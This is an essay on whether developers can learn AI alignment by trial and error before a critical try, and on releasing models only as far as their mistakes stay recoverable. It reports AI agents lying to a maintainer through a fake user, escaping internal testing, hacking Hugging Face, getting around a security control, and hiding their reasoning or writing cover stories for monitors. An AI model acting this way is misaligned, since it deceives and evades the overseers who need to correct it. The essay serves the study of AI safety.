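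People can also fail to notice a danger because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI system to design a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, although the AI would have told him. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the danger, because the generator doesn't explode in normal use. Nobody could withdraw the plans afterwards, so missing the danger early could lead to a failure that people can't survive.

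Even if an AI could tell people which questions to ask, a correct warning doesn't help with detection if the person who receives it can't check it. Wentworth gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder out of dung, charcoal and sulphur. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them. He could follow the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

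Leaded petrol shows how delay can hide a failure. It made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test could not have shown what it would do to people over decades. The harm was also hard to attribute, because it included lower intelligence and greater aggression, which have many other possible causes. Experts help only if people can recognise good ones, and Wentworth points out that people who know little about software can't reliably tell a good software engineer from a bad one. This is a particular problem for attribution, because the wrong expert may confidently identify the wrong cause.

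Wentworth borrows his last example from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. An AI system that learned from Bob's approval might learn to persuade him instead. Detection fails here because nobody has a reliable measure of success. Christiano thought people could gradually lose influence over society this way without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

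Apart from the sudden jump, these problems mainly stop people from noticing or explaining a failure. Wentworth's argument therefore depends less than Yudkowsky's on predictions about superintelligence, and much of it applies to ordinary AI products. It also makes Yudkowsky's worry more serious, because people who don't notice the early failures will reach the critical try having learned little from them.

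### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity. But he says Yudkowsky sometimes treats this as though developers could learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot, for example by building small models that fail in the ways they are worried about.

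This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who did say that weaker systems provide information. The two disagree more about how much of that information will still apply at the critical level. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities gradually rise, so that good behaviour never has to carry over in one step from a weak system to a vastly stronger one. He also doubts that AI systems will hide great abilities until they are ready to strike, because training favours systems that do impressive things. A system able to build the most dangerous technology should therefore come after others that have openly done slightly less impressive things.

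Christiano also rejects the inference from deception. He argues that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous, and that if they solve it, they can go on to study the problems that come after it. If they don't solve it, they have already failed, and the later problems make no difference. On this argument, deception is one large obstacle, and the problems hidden behind it don't make success much less likely.

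AI agents far short of superintelligence have since deceived people, which supports Christiano on this point. Researchers have real examples to study earlier than Yudkowsky's account implied. But they can study only the deception that somebody caught, and methods that work on clumsy deception may not work on skilled deception.

Gradual progress may not close the gap. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that AI could improve gradually until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. Even without a jump, a small gain in ability can change what a system can get away with. A model might become only slightly better at hacking in a month, yet that could be enough for it to escape successfully. If it had been behaving well only because an escape would fail, its behaviour could change abruptly.

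Christiano's largest concession is that commercial failure won't force companies to solve alignment in time, because they can probably build valuable AI products without solving it. Engineers, by contrast, had to learn why boilers exploded because customers wouldn't keep buying boilers that did. He concluded that the critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

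### Making hidden problems visible

Several readers of Wentworth's essay replied that how well iteration works varies by field, depending on how quickly and clearly researchers get feedback, and that researchers can sometimes turn a problem that is hard to see into one they can work on. One of their examples is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its trainers can't check the answer. Researchers can make progress on this partly on paper. One proposes a training method, another describes a system that would pass the training and still give false reports, and they revise the method. Others build test beds, artificial situations with a known fault, to see whether their safety methods catch it.

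Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible is one of the main ways to make progress, which is why he values interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. These methods could help with the executive's unreported errors, because a tester can plant an error and see whether anyone reports it. They would help less with the fusion generator, because somebody has to think of a danger before building a test for it.

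The most detailed account of how iteration might succeed is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Harms, 2025), which considers whether developers could start with an AI that usually accepts correction and improve it until it is fully corrigible. Harms imagines a system called Yunna, whose thousands of copies work together like a team of very clever people. Humans decide how many copies run, how fast they run and what information they receive. They can read Yunna's reasoning, specialists study its internals, and its training rewards it for reporting signs of its own misalignment.

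Harms goes through Wentworth's failures and finds that each could still happen. Yunna might learn to look corrigible, or might subtly persuade its overseers to accept its own mistaken idea of corrigibility. But he thinks careful people could notice a jump in ability and stop, and that a system with a habit of searching itself for faults would help them find deception. To estimate the odds, he groups the problems into three and guesses that capability jumps have a 25 per cent chance of causing disaster, deception 50 per cent, and confusion about the goal 70 per cent. The chance of avoiding all three is

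0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. This treats the dangers as independent. If they tended to occur in the same futures, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent with the same guesses, because a world that avoided the confusion might avoid the other two as well. Harms offers the figure as thinking aloud, and he considers it reckless to try to build a corrigible superintelligence. He disputes only Wentworth's certainty that it would fail.

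In the comments, Wentworth objected that training selects directly for what a system does, but not for how it thinks. A system could earn good ratings by only appearing to search its own mind for faults. Harms compared this to teaching algebra with cookies as rewards. A pupil who gives the right answer might be cheating, but the teacher can remove the pupil's devices, leave the room and set harder questions, and each test the pupil passes is some evidence of understanding. He acknowledged that tests of ability reveal less about motives, especially if the pupil knows about the test. Wentworth thought that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring, and may not even know which way a result should change their minds.

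Harms is right that a list of serious obstacles doesn't prove they can't be overcome. Indirect evidence can also be useful, as when doctors traced a rare cancer to DES. But an AI, unlike a cancer, could recognise a test and behave differently, and Harms's own estimate would be a very poor basis for a decision that could kill everyone.

The replies refute the claim that developers can learn nothing useful before the critical try, and they make it hard to argue that failure is certain. But people will still have to trust a system at some point in a situation where nobody could safely have tested it. The replies also do little to help a developer whose training has been hiding faults, unless that developer looks for them.

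### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried about how soon this could happen. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened them by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

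The reason Christiano gave in Toronto resembles Wentworth's story about the executive, and it concerns a kind of training he helped invent. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, explains that this training rewards AI systems for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's human maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied and created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, Christiano wrote in September that reinforcement learning might lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents showed this was more than a theoretical possibility.

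Kapoor and Narayanan drew some comfort from how bad the agents in the year's incidents were at hiding. Christiano said that recent events were roughly what he would expect shortly before something very bad happened. Both readings fit the evidence so far. Which is closer to the truth depends on how long agents remain bad at hiding and how quickly people respond. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes inside OpenAI to May. OpenAI gave its first public account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the events had been much worse than OpenAI had implied.

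A rapid rise in AI capability would leave developers little time to correct failures. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If a developer needs two months to find a fault, explain it and test a correction, it can complete six rounds in a year but only one in three months. Christiano also warned that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results of each round harder to trust. He told Patel that companies' governance is probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

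His percentages are personal judgments that depend heavily on his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Someone who thinks superintelligence is much less likely to arrive that soon should also expect a lower risk of takeover in that year. Other specialists are at least as worried about the eventual outcome. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent.

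Christiano wants developers to slow down before they see proof of danger, because they may be unable to slow down afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop theft, so if a company paused a dangerous project, a rival could steal its methods and carry on. He estimates that fixing the security would take at least several months and perhaps a year, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms in the meantime.

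## The case for releasing only as far as mistakes stay recoverable

How a developer releases an AI system partly determines whether people can survive, notice and explain its failures. A fault that does no harm while fifty employees use a model under supervision could be disastrous once the model runs a country's payments. Supporters of a third position conclude that developers should expand who uses a system and what it can affect only while people could still recover from its mistakes.

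Wildavsky objected to making innovators prove in advance that something new will do no harm. Under this position, they only have to show that people could cope with a mistake at the next step and fix the system. The position also incorporates part of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument by ruling out any step whose failure nobody could survive, though someone still has to judge which steps those are.

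### Making trial and error possible

Morone and Woodhouse concluded that when a problem doesn't suit trial and error, people should change the circumstances until it does. If errors could be severe, they should limit the consequences first. If feedback is slow, they can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. If causes are hard to separate, they can run pilot programmes that hold other influences steady. Their book describes five strategies that American regulators had used, often without a clear plan.

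Protections put in place from the start make failures survivable. Early nuclear power plants had containment buildings designed to hold in radioactive material after the worst accident regulators thought credible. In the mid-1960s, reactors became so large that nobody could guarantee containment, so regulators turned to emergency cooling and other back-ups to stop an error from causing a meltdown.

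When nobody knows how bad a danger is, caution means demanding more protection than the expected danger requires. Reactor designers, for example, allowed for higher temperatures and pressures than they expected. But caution can go too far. The Delaney Clause, an American rule against adding any amount of a carcinogen to food, became unrealistic once chemists could detect traces of questionable substances in virtually everything people eat.

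Testing helps with detection and attribution because it produces failures early and in conditions where people can isolate the cause. In 1985 engineers in Idaho let a small reactor lose its coolant to study the radioactive products that a serious accident would release. But a meltdown can happen in many ways, and even several full-scale tests would have shown only a few of them.

Setting priorities helps people find failures when there are too many possible sources to watch. The US Environmental Protection Agency ranked chemicals by production volume, similarity to known carcinogens and how people came into contact with them. The ranking was rough and bound to miss some dangers.

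The remaining strategy is to prepare to learn from error by arranging for reports to reach people who can act on them. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up an institute to collect and analyse reactor incidents. Morone and Woodhouse thought the ideal might be one supplier selling one standard reactor to one customer, because a lesson from any reactor would then apply to all. AI has a similar advantage when millions of people use the same model, though they also share its faults.

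Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to using the whole system. In the mid-1970s scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause epidemics. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, including the use of organisms unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers then tested worst-case scenarios. As the results and ordinary experience proved reassuring, the institutes relaxed the rules in stages and eventually dropped all the bans and most of the containment.

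Morone and Woodhouse admit that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their cases, because the danger was unusually easy to contain and test. Nuclear regulators mostly tightened the rules as they learned more. AI is harder than recombinant DNA in at least one respect, because some AI systems can tell when they are being tested, which makes a series of reassuring results weaker evidence for relaxing the rules.

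### Restricting a model after release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, applied similar ideas to AI when developers had given little public attention to what they would do if a released model proved dangerous. They expected testing before release to miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and others arise when people make an existing model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

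One process for handling incidents, borrowed from cybersecurity, has four stages: the developer prepares, monitors the model, acts on an incident, and then recovers and reviews what happened. To contain an incident, the developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, forbid risky uses, or shut it down. The milder restrictions do less damage to customers, so a developer can justify imposing them before it is sure that anything is wrong.

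In one invented scenario, a model working on an antiviral drug hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. When customers mark more than 3 per cent of its answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. The odd answers these users still receive all concern biology, which helps the security team work out what is happening. The team leader shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. The partial restriction reduces the harm and preserves enough evidence for a diagnosis, but the customers least able to do without the model keep getting wrong answers until the shutdown.

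Shutting a model down gets harder as people come to rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to write into their contracts the right to restrict access, and to arrange fallback systems with customers before release. Growing dependence is Collingridge's entrenchment on a smaller scale, so a company has to keep checking that it can still withdraw a model. The plan also assumes that the developer hasn't published the model's weights.

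### Limited access and pauses in 2026

AI companies now have written frameworks that link precautions to a model's abilities. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some other work and was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. By September OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the critical level. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would restrict its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

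Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Both companies had released models to selected partners first. They had also paused some of their evaluations that summer, after models broke into outside computer systems during testing. Fortune (2026) reports that they used the time to add monitoring and other controls. Pausing the evaluations was a reasonable use of the recoverability rule, because testing a dangerous ability can itself cause harm.

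The two companies disagreed about whether safeguards alone could keep mistakes recoverable. Safeguards let a company keep learning from use, but they may fail in ways nobody has yet seen. A pause avoids that risk for a while, but achieves little unless the company uses it to find and fix faults. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that what matters is whether companies take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that whether they do would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. A company that sets its own standard can also change it when it becomes inconvenient.

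### Two economic models of waiting

Economists have tried to work out how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may prove disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A planner acting for society should switch a sector when

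extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then appear, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The argument for delay depends entirely on irreversibility, because if every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

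In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take twenty years to appear on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. After twenty years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent. The planner adopts the technology slowly at first, then faster, and reaches every sector after about forty years. If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost sixty years.

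A more capable technology should spread more slowly if the damage from its going wrong would exceed what it produces. Greater capability increases that damage, while most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. It could also let the less dangerous sectors go ahead and keep the technology out of the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about these results, and the forty-year figure depends on values that nobody knows well.

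Their calculation also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models the case where only use reveals the harm. If a harmful technology has reached 30 per cent of its possible users, people have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm in that period. If they can reverse adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. If they can't, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more careful but may persuade a mildly pessimistic one to try the technology on a small scale.

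### A worked example

Suppose people could use a new AI system for two periods. If everyone uses it, society gains 10 in each period if the system is harmless, and loses 45 if it is harmful. There is a one-in-five chance that it is harmful. The average result per period is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1

so nobody who expected to learn nothing would release it. The table gives the average total over both periods for three choices in the first. In the second period, people withdraw the system if they have found harm and are able to, and otherwise do whatever looks best. When only use reveals harm, the chance of finding it equals the share of people using the system, as in Gans's model. When only laboratory work reveals it, researchers find the harm in four out of five harmful systems.

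| What reveals the harm | Can people undo the release? | Wait | Release to 40 per cent | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | 0 | 2.2 | 7 |
| Use | No | 0 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Laboratory work | Yes | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Laboratory work | No | 6.2 | 2.9 | −2 |

In the top row, people learn nothing by waiting, so they still won't release the system in the second period. If they release it to everyone at once, they lose 1 on average in the first period, but they can then withdraw a harmful system and keep a harmless one, which is worth 8 on average in the second.

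When they can't undo the release, the same choice risks too much harm, because finding out about it wouldn't let them reverse it. A release to 40 per cent is slightly better than waiting. If the possible loss were 60 instead of 45, an irreversible release of any size would do worse on average than none. It would then be best never to release the system, even though nobody would find out whether it was safe. In the bottom two rows, researchers can learn without releasing anything, so waiting is best.

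The gain from a limited release is small largely because of the assumption that a small trial teaches little. Good monitoring can make such a trial worthwhile. If a closely monitored release to 10 per cent of users would reveal the harm nine times in ten, it would be worth 6.2 even if nobody could undo it. If the same release revealed the harm only one time in ten, it would lose 0.2.

The top row also favours releasing to everyone at once only because the calculation treats a loss of 45 as bearable. If a full-scale failure might kill everyone, people can't count on being there to withdraw the system. In a later commentary on AI regulation, Gans (2024) argues for finding ways to make adoption more reversible, possibly by reforming institutions and infrastructure. In the example, that would move society from the second row to the first.

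### What a small release can miss

A limited release can miss rare failures, and the failures it reveals may differ from those in a wide release. A trial of the hospital summariser at a well-staffed teaching hospital might catch every missing allergy because a pharmacist checks each chart. That result would be little evidence of how safe the summariser is in a clinic where one tired doctor relies on it. Similarly, trusted testers can look for ways to misuse Astra's cyber abilities but may not think of everything criminals would try.

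Some effects also depend on many people using a system at once. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour once it is widely deployed. A developer can partly correct for this by choosing varied users and settings for each stage, such as a rushed clinic as well as a teaching hospital, but a small trial can't reproduce the effects of mass use. For those effects, the recoverability rule requires a way to reverse course after wide release, and the growing dependence that O'Brien and colleagues describe makes this difficult.

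Competitors may also refuse to wait, so a company that withdraws a model for safety reasons can lose customers to them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours. Fortune (2026) quotes an AI researcher named Marks as saying that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

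This is a serious objection, but how far it applies depends on the kind of failure. If a company holds back a model because of a fault peculiar to that model, a rival's release doesn't cause the same harm, and the delay still protects people. If the danger comes from an ability that several companies' models will soon have, one company's restraint may only postpone the harm by a few months. Preventing it would take rules that bind every company, like the taxes and restrictions that Acemoglu and Lensman propose.

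### The dispute over internal-only models

The most cautious form of limited release is to keep a model inside the company that made it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and data generation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release it and says it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to release.

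By November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep all future frontier models (the most capable ones) for internal use. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

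OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Recent events support Anthropic's reply. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta found similar behaviour in their own tests, and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. None of this required a public release. A model that writes a company's code and can reach the internet may have more opportunity to do harm than one that answers customers' questions,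 even if far fewer people use it. An unnoticed fault in an internal model could also spread to released models if the company trains them on data the internal model generated.

If a company keeps a model internal, it can shut down every copy it controls, customers don't come to depend on the model, and criminals can't buy access. But fewer people see how the model behaves, and those who do may learn less than they think. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, a period of internal use without visible problems is poor evidence that a company can safely give a model more access to customers or to its own systems.

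A company that follows the recoverability rule therefore has to apply it from the first time it runs a model, by limiting what the model can reach and how many copies run at once. If the company can't contain the model even with those limits, its remaining option is to delay training until it can. Anthropic told Mills that it had already delayed one recent system's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, to allow for more security.

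## Which failures can be survived and undone

People disagree about whether AI's failures are survivable partly because "irreversible" can describe four situations. A failure may leave nobody able to respond. It may be permanent for its victims while everyone else carries on. Its source may be impossible to withdraw. Or people may depend too heavily on a faulty system to switch it off.

### Who survives and who learns

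If a failure leaves people unable to respond, they can't learn from it either. The extreme case is the critical try, but a smaller failure can also disable the tools people need to repair it. In October 2021 a faulty command during routine maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet. The outage also disabled many of the tools Facebook's engineers would have used to fix it, so some had to go to the data centres and get past the physical security. Facebook recovered within hours because systems outside the company were still working. If AI systems ran the power grid, the telephone network and the engineers' repair software, one shared fault could disable all three at once.

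When harm is permanent only for its victims, other people can still learn from it. A court that relied on a faulty risk score can release a prisoner, but it can't give back the years already served. The court and the software company can still learn from the error, which can benefit other defendants. The longer that takes, the more people suffer the same harm.

If the source of a failure can't be recalled, a fix reaches only new copies and the users who choose to update, even if everyone survives the failure and the developer knows exactly how to fix the fault. Anyone who profits from the fault will keep the old version.

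Dependence on a system makes its failures irreversible more gradually. Suppose a hospital's record summariser develops a fault that will do £3 million of harm in the three months it takes to repair. In the first year, the hospital could return to its old process during the repair for £500,000, so withdrawing the system is worthwhile. Five years later, the staff who knew the old process have left, and withdrawal would cost £10 million. The fault is no worse and the hospital understands it just as well, but leaving the system running is now cheaper. Keeping a few staff trained in the old process would have kept withdrawal affordable.

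### The two buttons

Learning theorists call a state a "trap" if a learner can enter it but never leave, with permanent loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In a version with two buttons, one gives the learner a good life forever and the other kills it. The buttons look identical, and the learner knows nothing else about them.

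Suppose the learner presses the left button with probability p and the right one otherwise. It dies with probability p if the left button is fatal and 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no method of choosing a button can guarantee better than even odds of survival. A learner that presses neither button is safe, but it never learns which one is fatal.

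If the bad button cost only £1, the problem would be easy because the learner could press one button, see what happened and switch if necessary. It would lose at most £1, an average of a tenth of a penny per round over a thousand rounds. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on mistakes being recoverable. Their designers assume that losses are limited, that the learner can return to any earlier state, or that somebody will reset it.

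### Exploring until something goes wrong

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied agents that choose actions, observe rewards and try to earn more. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a low standard, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. Even so, they showed that in a dangerous environment such an agent will almost certainly eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

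The proof starts from an action that has given poor results a hundred times. The agent can't rule out a world that has behaved identically so far but will give perfect rewards forever after the next attempt. If it gave up, it would fail to be optimal in that world, so it has to keep trying everything, without end. If one course of action has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

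(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37 per cent after a hundred attempts and 0.004 per cent after a thousand. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunity to destroy itself disappears for good. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself.

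The result assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns near-perfect rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It describes the very long run, so it doesn't predict when a disaster will happen. It also doesn't apply to an agent that sometimes stops experimenting because the risk outweighs the likely benefit, but such an agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy eventually.

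Wildavsky's case for small trials still holds despite this result, because a society can decline a trial that looks too dangerous. But people then have to judge the danger before the trial, and Wildavsky doubted that they were good at that.

### Learning by asking for help

A learner can avoid some dangerous experiments if someone more knowledgeable shows it what to do. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that it hands over control less and less often.

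Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, where entering a trap brought a penalty at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over twenty runs, Mentee handed over about 7 per cent of its steps to the mentor and did better on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proof doesn't make Mentee safe overall, because the agent could still enter a trap while acting on its own if it drew the wrong conclusion from what it had seen.

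*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gave a guarantee for learners with a mentor, but only in environments with a finite number of states. A learner can eventually ask about every state there, whereas real situations never repeat exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) dropped that restriction. It uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, and its goal is to get through all the rounds without a catastrophe. This is much harder than doing well on average, because an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rounds.

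Their first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. In this worst case, the possible situations fall into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in the next. The agent keeps having to guess in regions it has never asked about, and the small risks add up.

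The guarantee requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern simple enough for ordinary methods to learn. (For some patterns, it also requires that no adversary can choose the exact situations the agent meets.) The other main assumption, local generalization, is that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

safety lost by reusing the advice ≤ L × distance between the two situations

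The agent does what it thinks the mentor would most likely do, but asks the mentor when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. As the number of rounds grows, both its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

They may fall very slowly. Leaving out a minor factor, the proven limit on the extra risk shrinks in proportion to

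T^(−1/(2n + 1))

where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving the limit takes eight times as many rounds with one feature and about two million times as many with ten, and a patient's record has far more than ten. The formula gives only an upper limit, so an agent might do much better in practice, but the proof doesn't promise that it will.

The later paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends the guarantee to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, without resets to the environment. It still assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which real systems can't do. It also leaves out learning from experiences that are bad but not fatal, as when someone recovers from food poisoning and becomes more careful. Supporters of deployment rely on this kind of learning, so the theorem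 neither supports nor refutes them on that point.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option to do nothing, which is always safe but teaches the agent nothing. They prove that an agent can face an infinite expected loss if it always acts in the first round, however strange the situation. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can learn safely. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations and does nothing where the evidence already shows harm.

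Liaw and Plaut's work is the closest mathematical counterpart to releasing AI only as far as its mistakes stay recoverable. It relies on the assumption that outcomes change gradually as situations become less familiar. Yudkowsky expects outcomes to change abruptly at the critical level of capability, where a slightly more capable system could turn a harmless failure into a fatal one.

### What help would mean in practice

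Plaut, Zhu and Russell have in mind mentors such as a doctor who supervises AI doctors or a driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle. They suggest that people should perhaps avoid any application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Even with a good mentor, the AI has to notice that it needs help and ask for it. When OpenAI's long-running model met a security control, it found a way around it instead of asking for help. The mentor also needs time to answer, and may have minutes to help a surgeon but perhaps only a second to help a driver. Thousands of agents working at once could ask more questions than any team could answer.

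The mentor must also recognise the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous courses of action only because those actions are complicated and unfamiliar, not because they recognise the danger. Such a mentor can demonstrate safe behaviour but may approve an AI's disastrous plan.

Nobody has yet handled an AI system that could take control from humanity, so people will be learners with the first one. Yudkowsky's imaginary textbook from the future would be an ideal mentor. Without it, developers have to combine theory, experiments on weaker systems and the option of waiting. Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to raising a child, since parents try to ensure that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. Parents know which falls are dangerous because other people have fallen before, but AI developers have no such experience with systems more capable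 than any that exist.

### When retraining can catch up

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when developers could do without this foresight. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small group of decisions matters little, so that people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. If circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

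His formal goal is for the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to stay within a fixed multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The product ρk is the damage the system could do before retraining. Because the total loss grows only with the square root of T, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows.

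Suppose an AI system handles a shop's refunds. Its worst possible decision costs £50, it makes 2,000 decisions a day, and retraining takes five days. It could do at most £500,000 of damage before it is corrected, which a large retailer could bear. If the same system could make payments of up to £1 million, the maximum would be £10 billion. The same model can therefore be low-stakes in one job and high-stakes in another. A company that runs a hundred copies also multiplies the number of decisions made before correction by a hundred, unless it retrains faster. Advocates of recoverable release can reduce the damage a single decision can do by limiting what a model can reach. They can reduce the number of decisions made before correction by limiting the number of copies or finding faults sooner.

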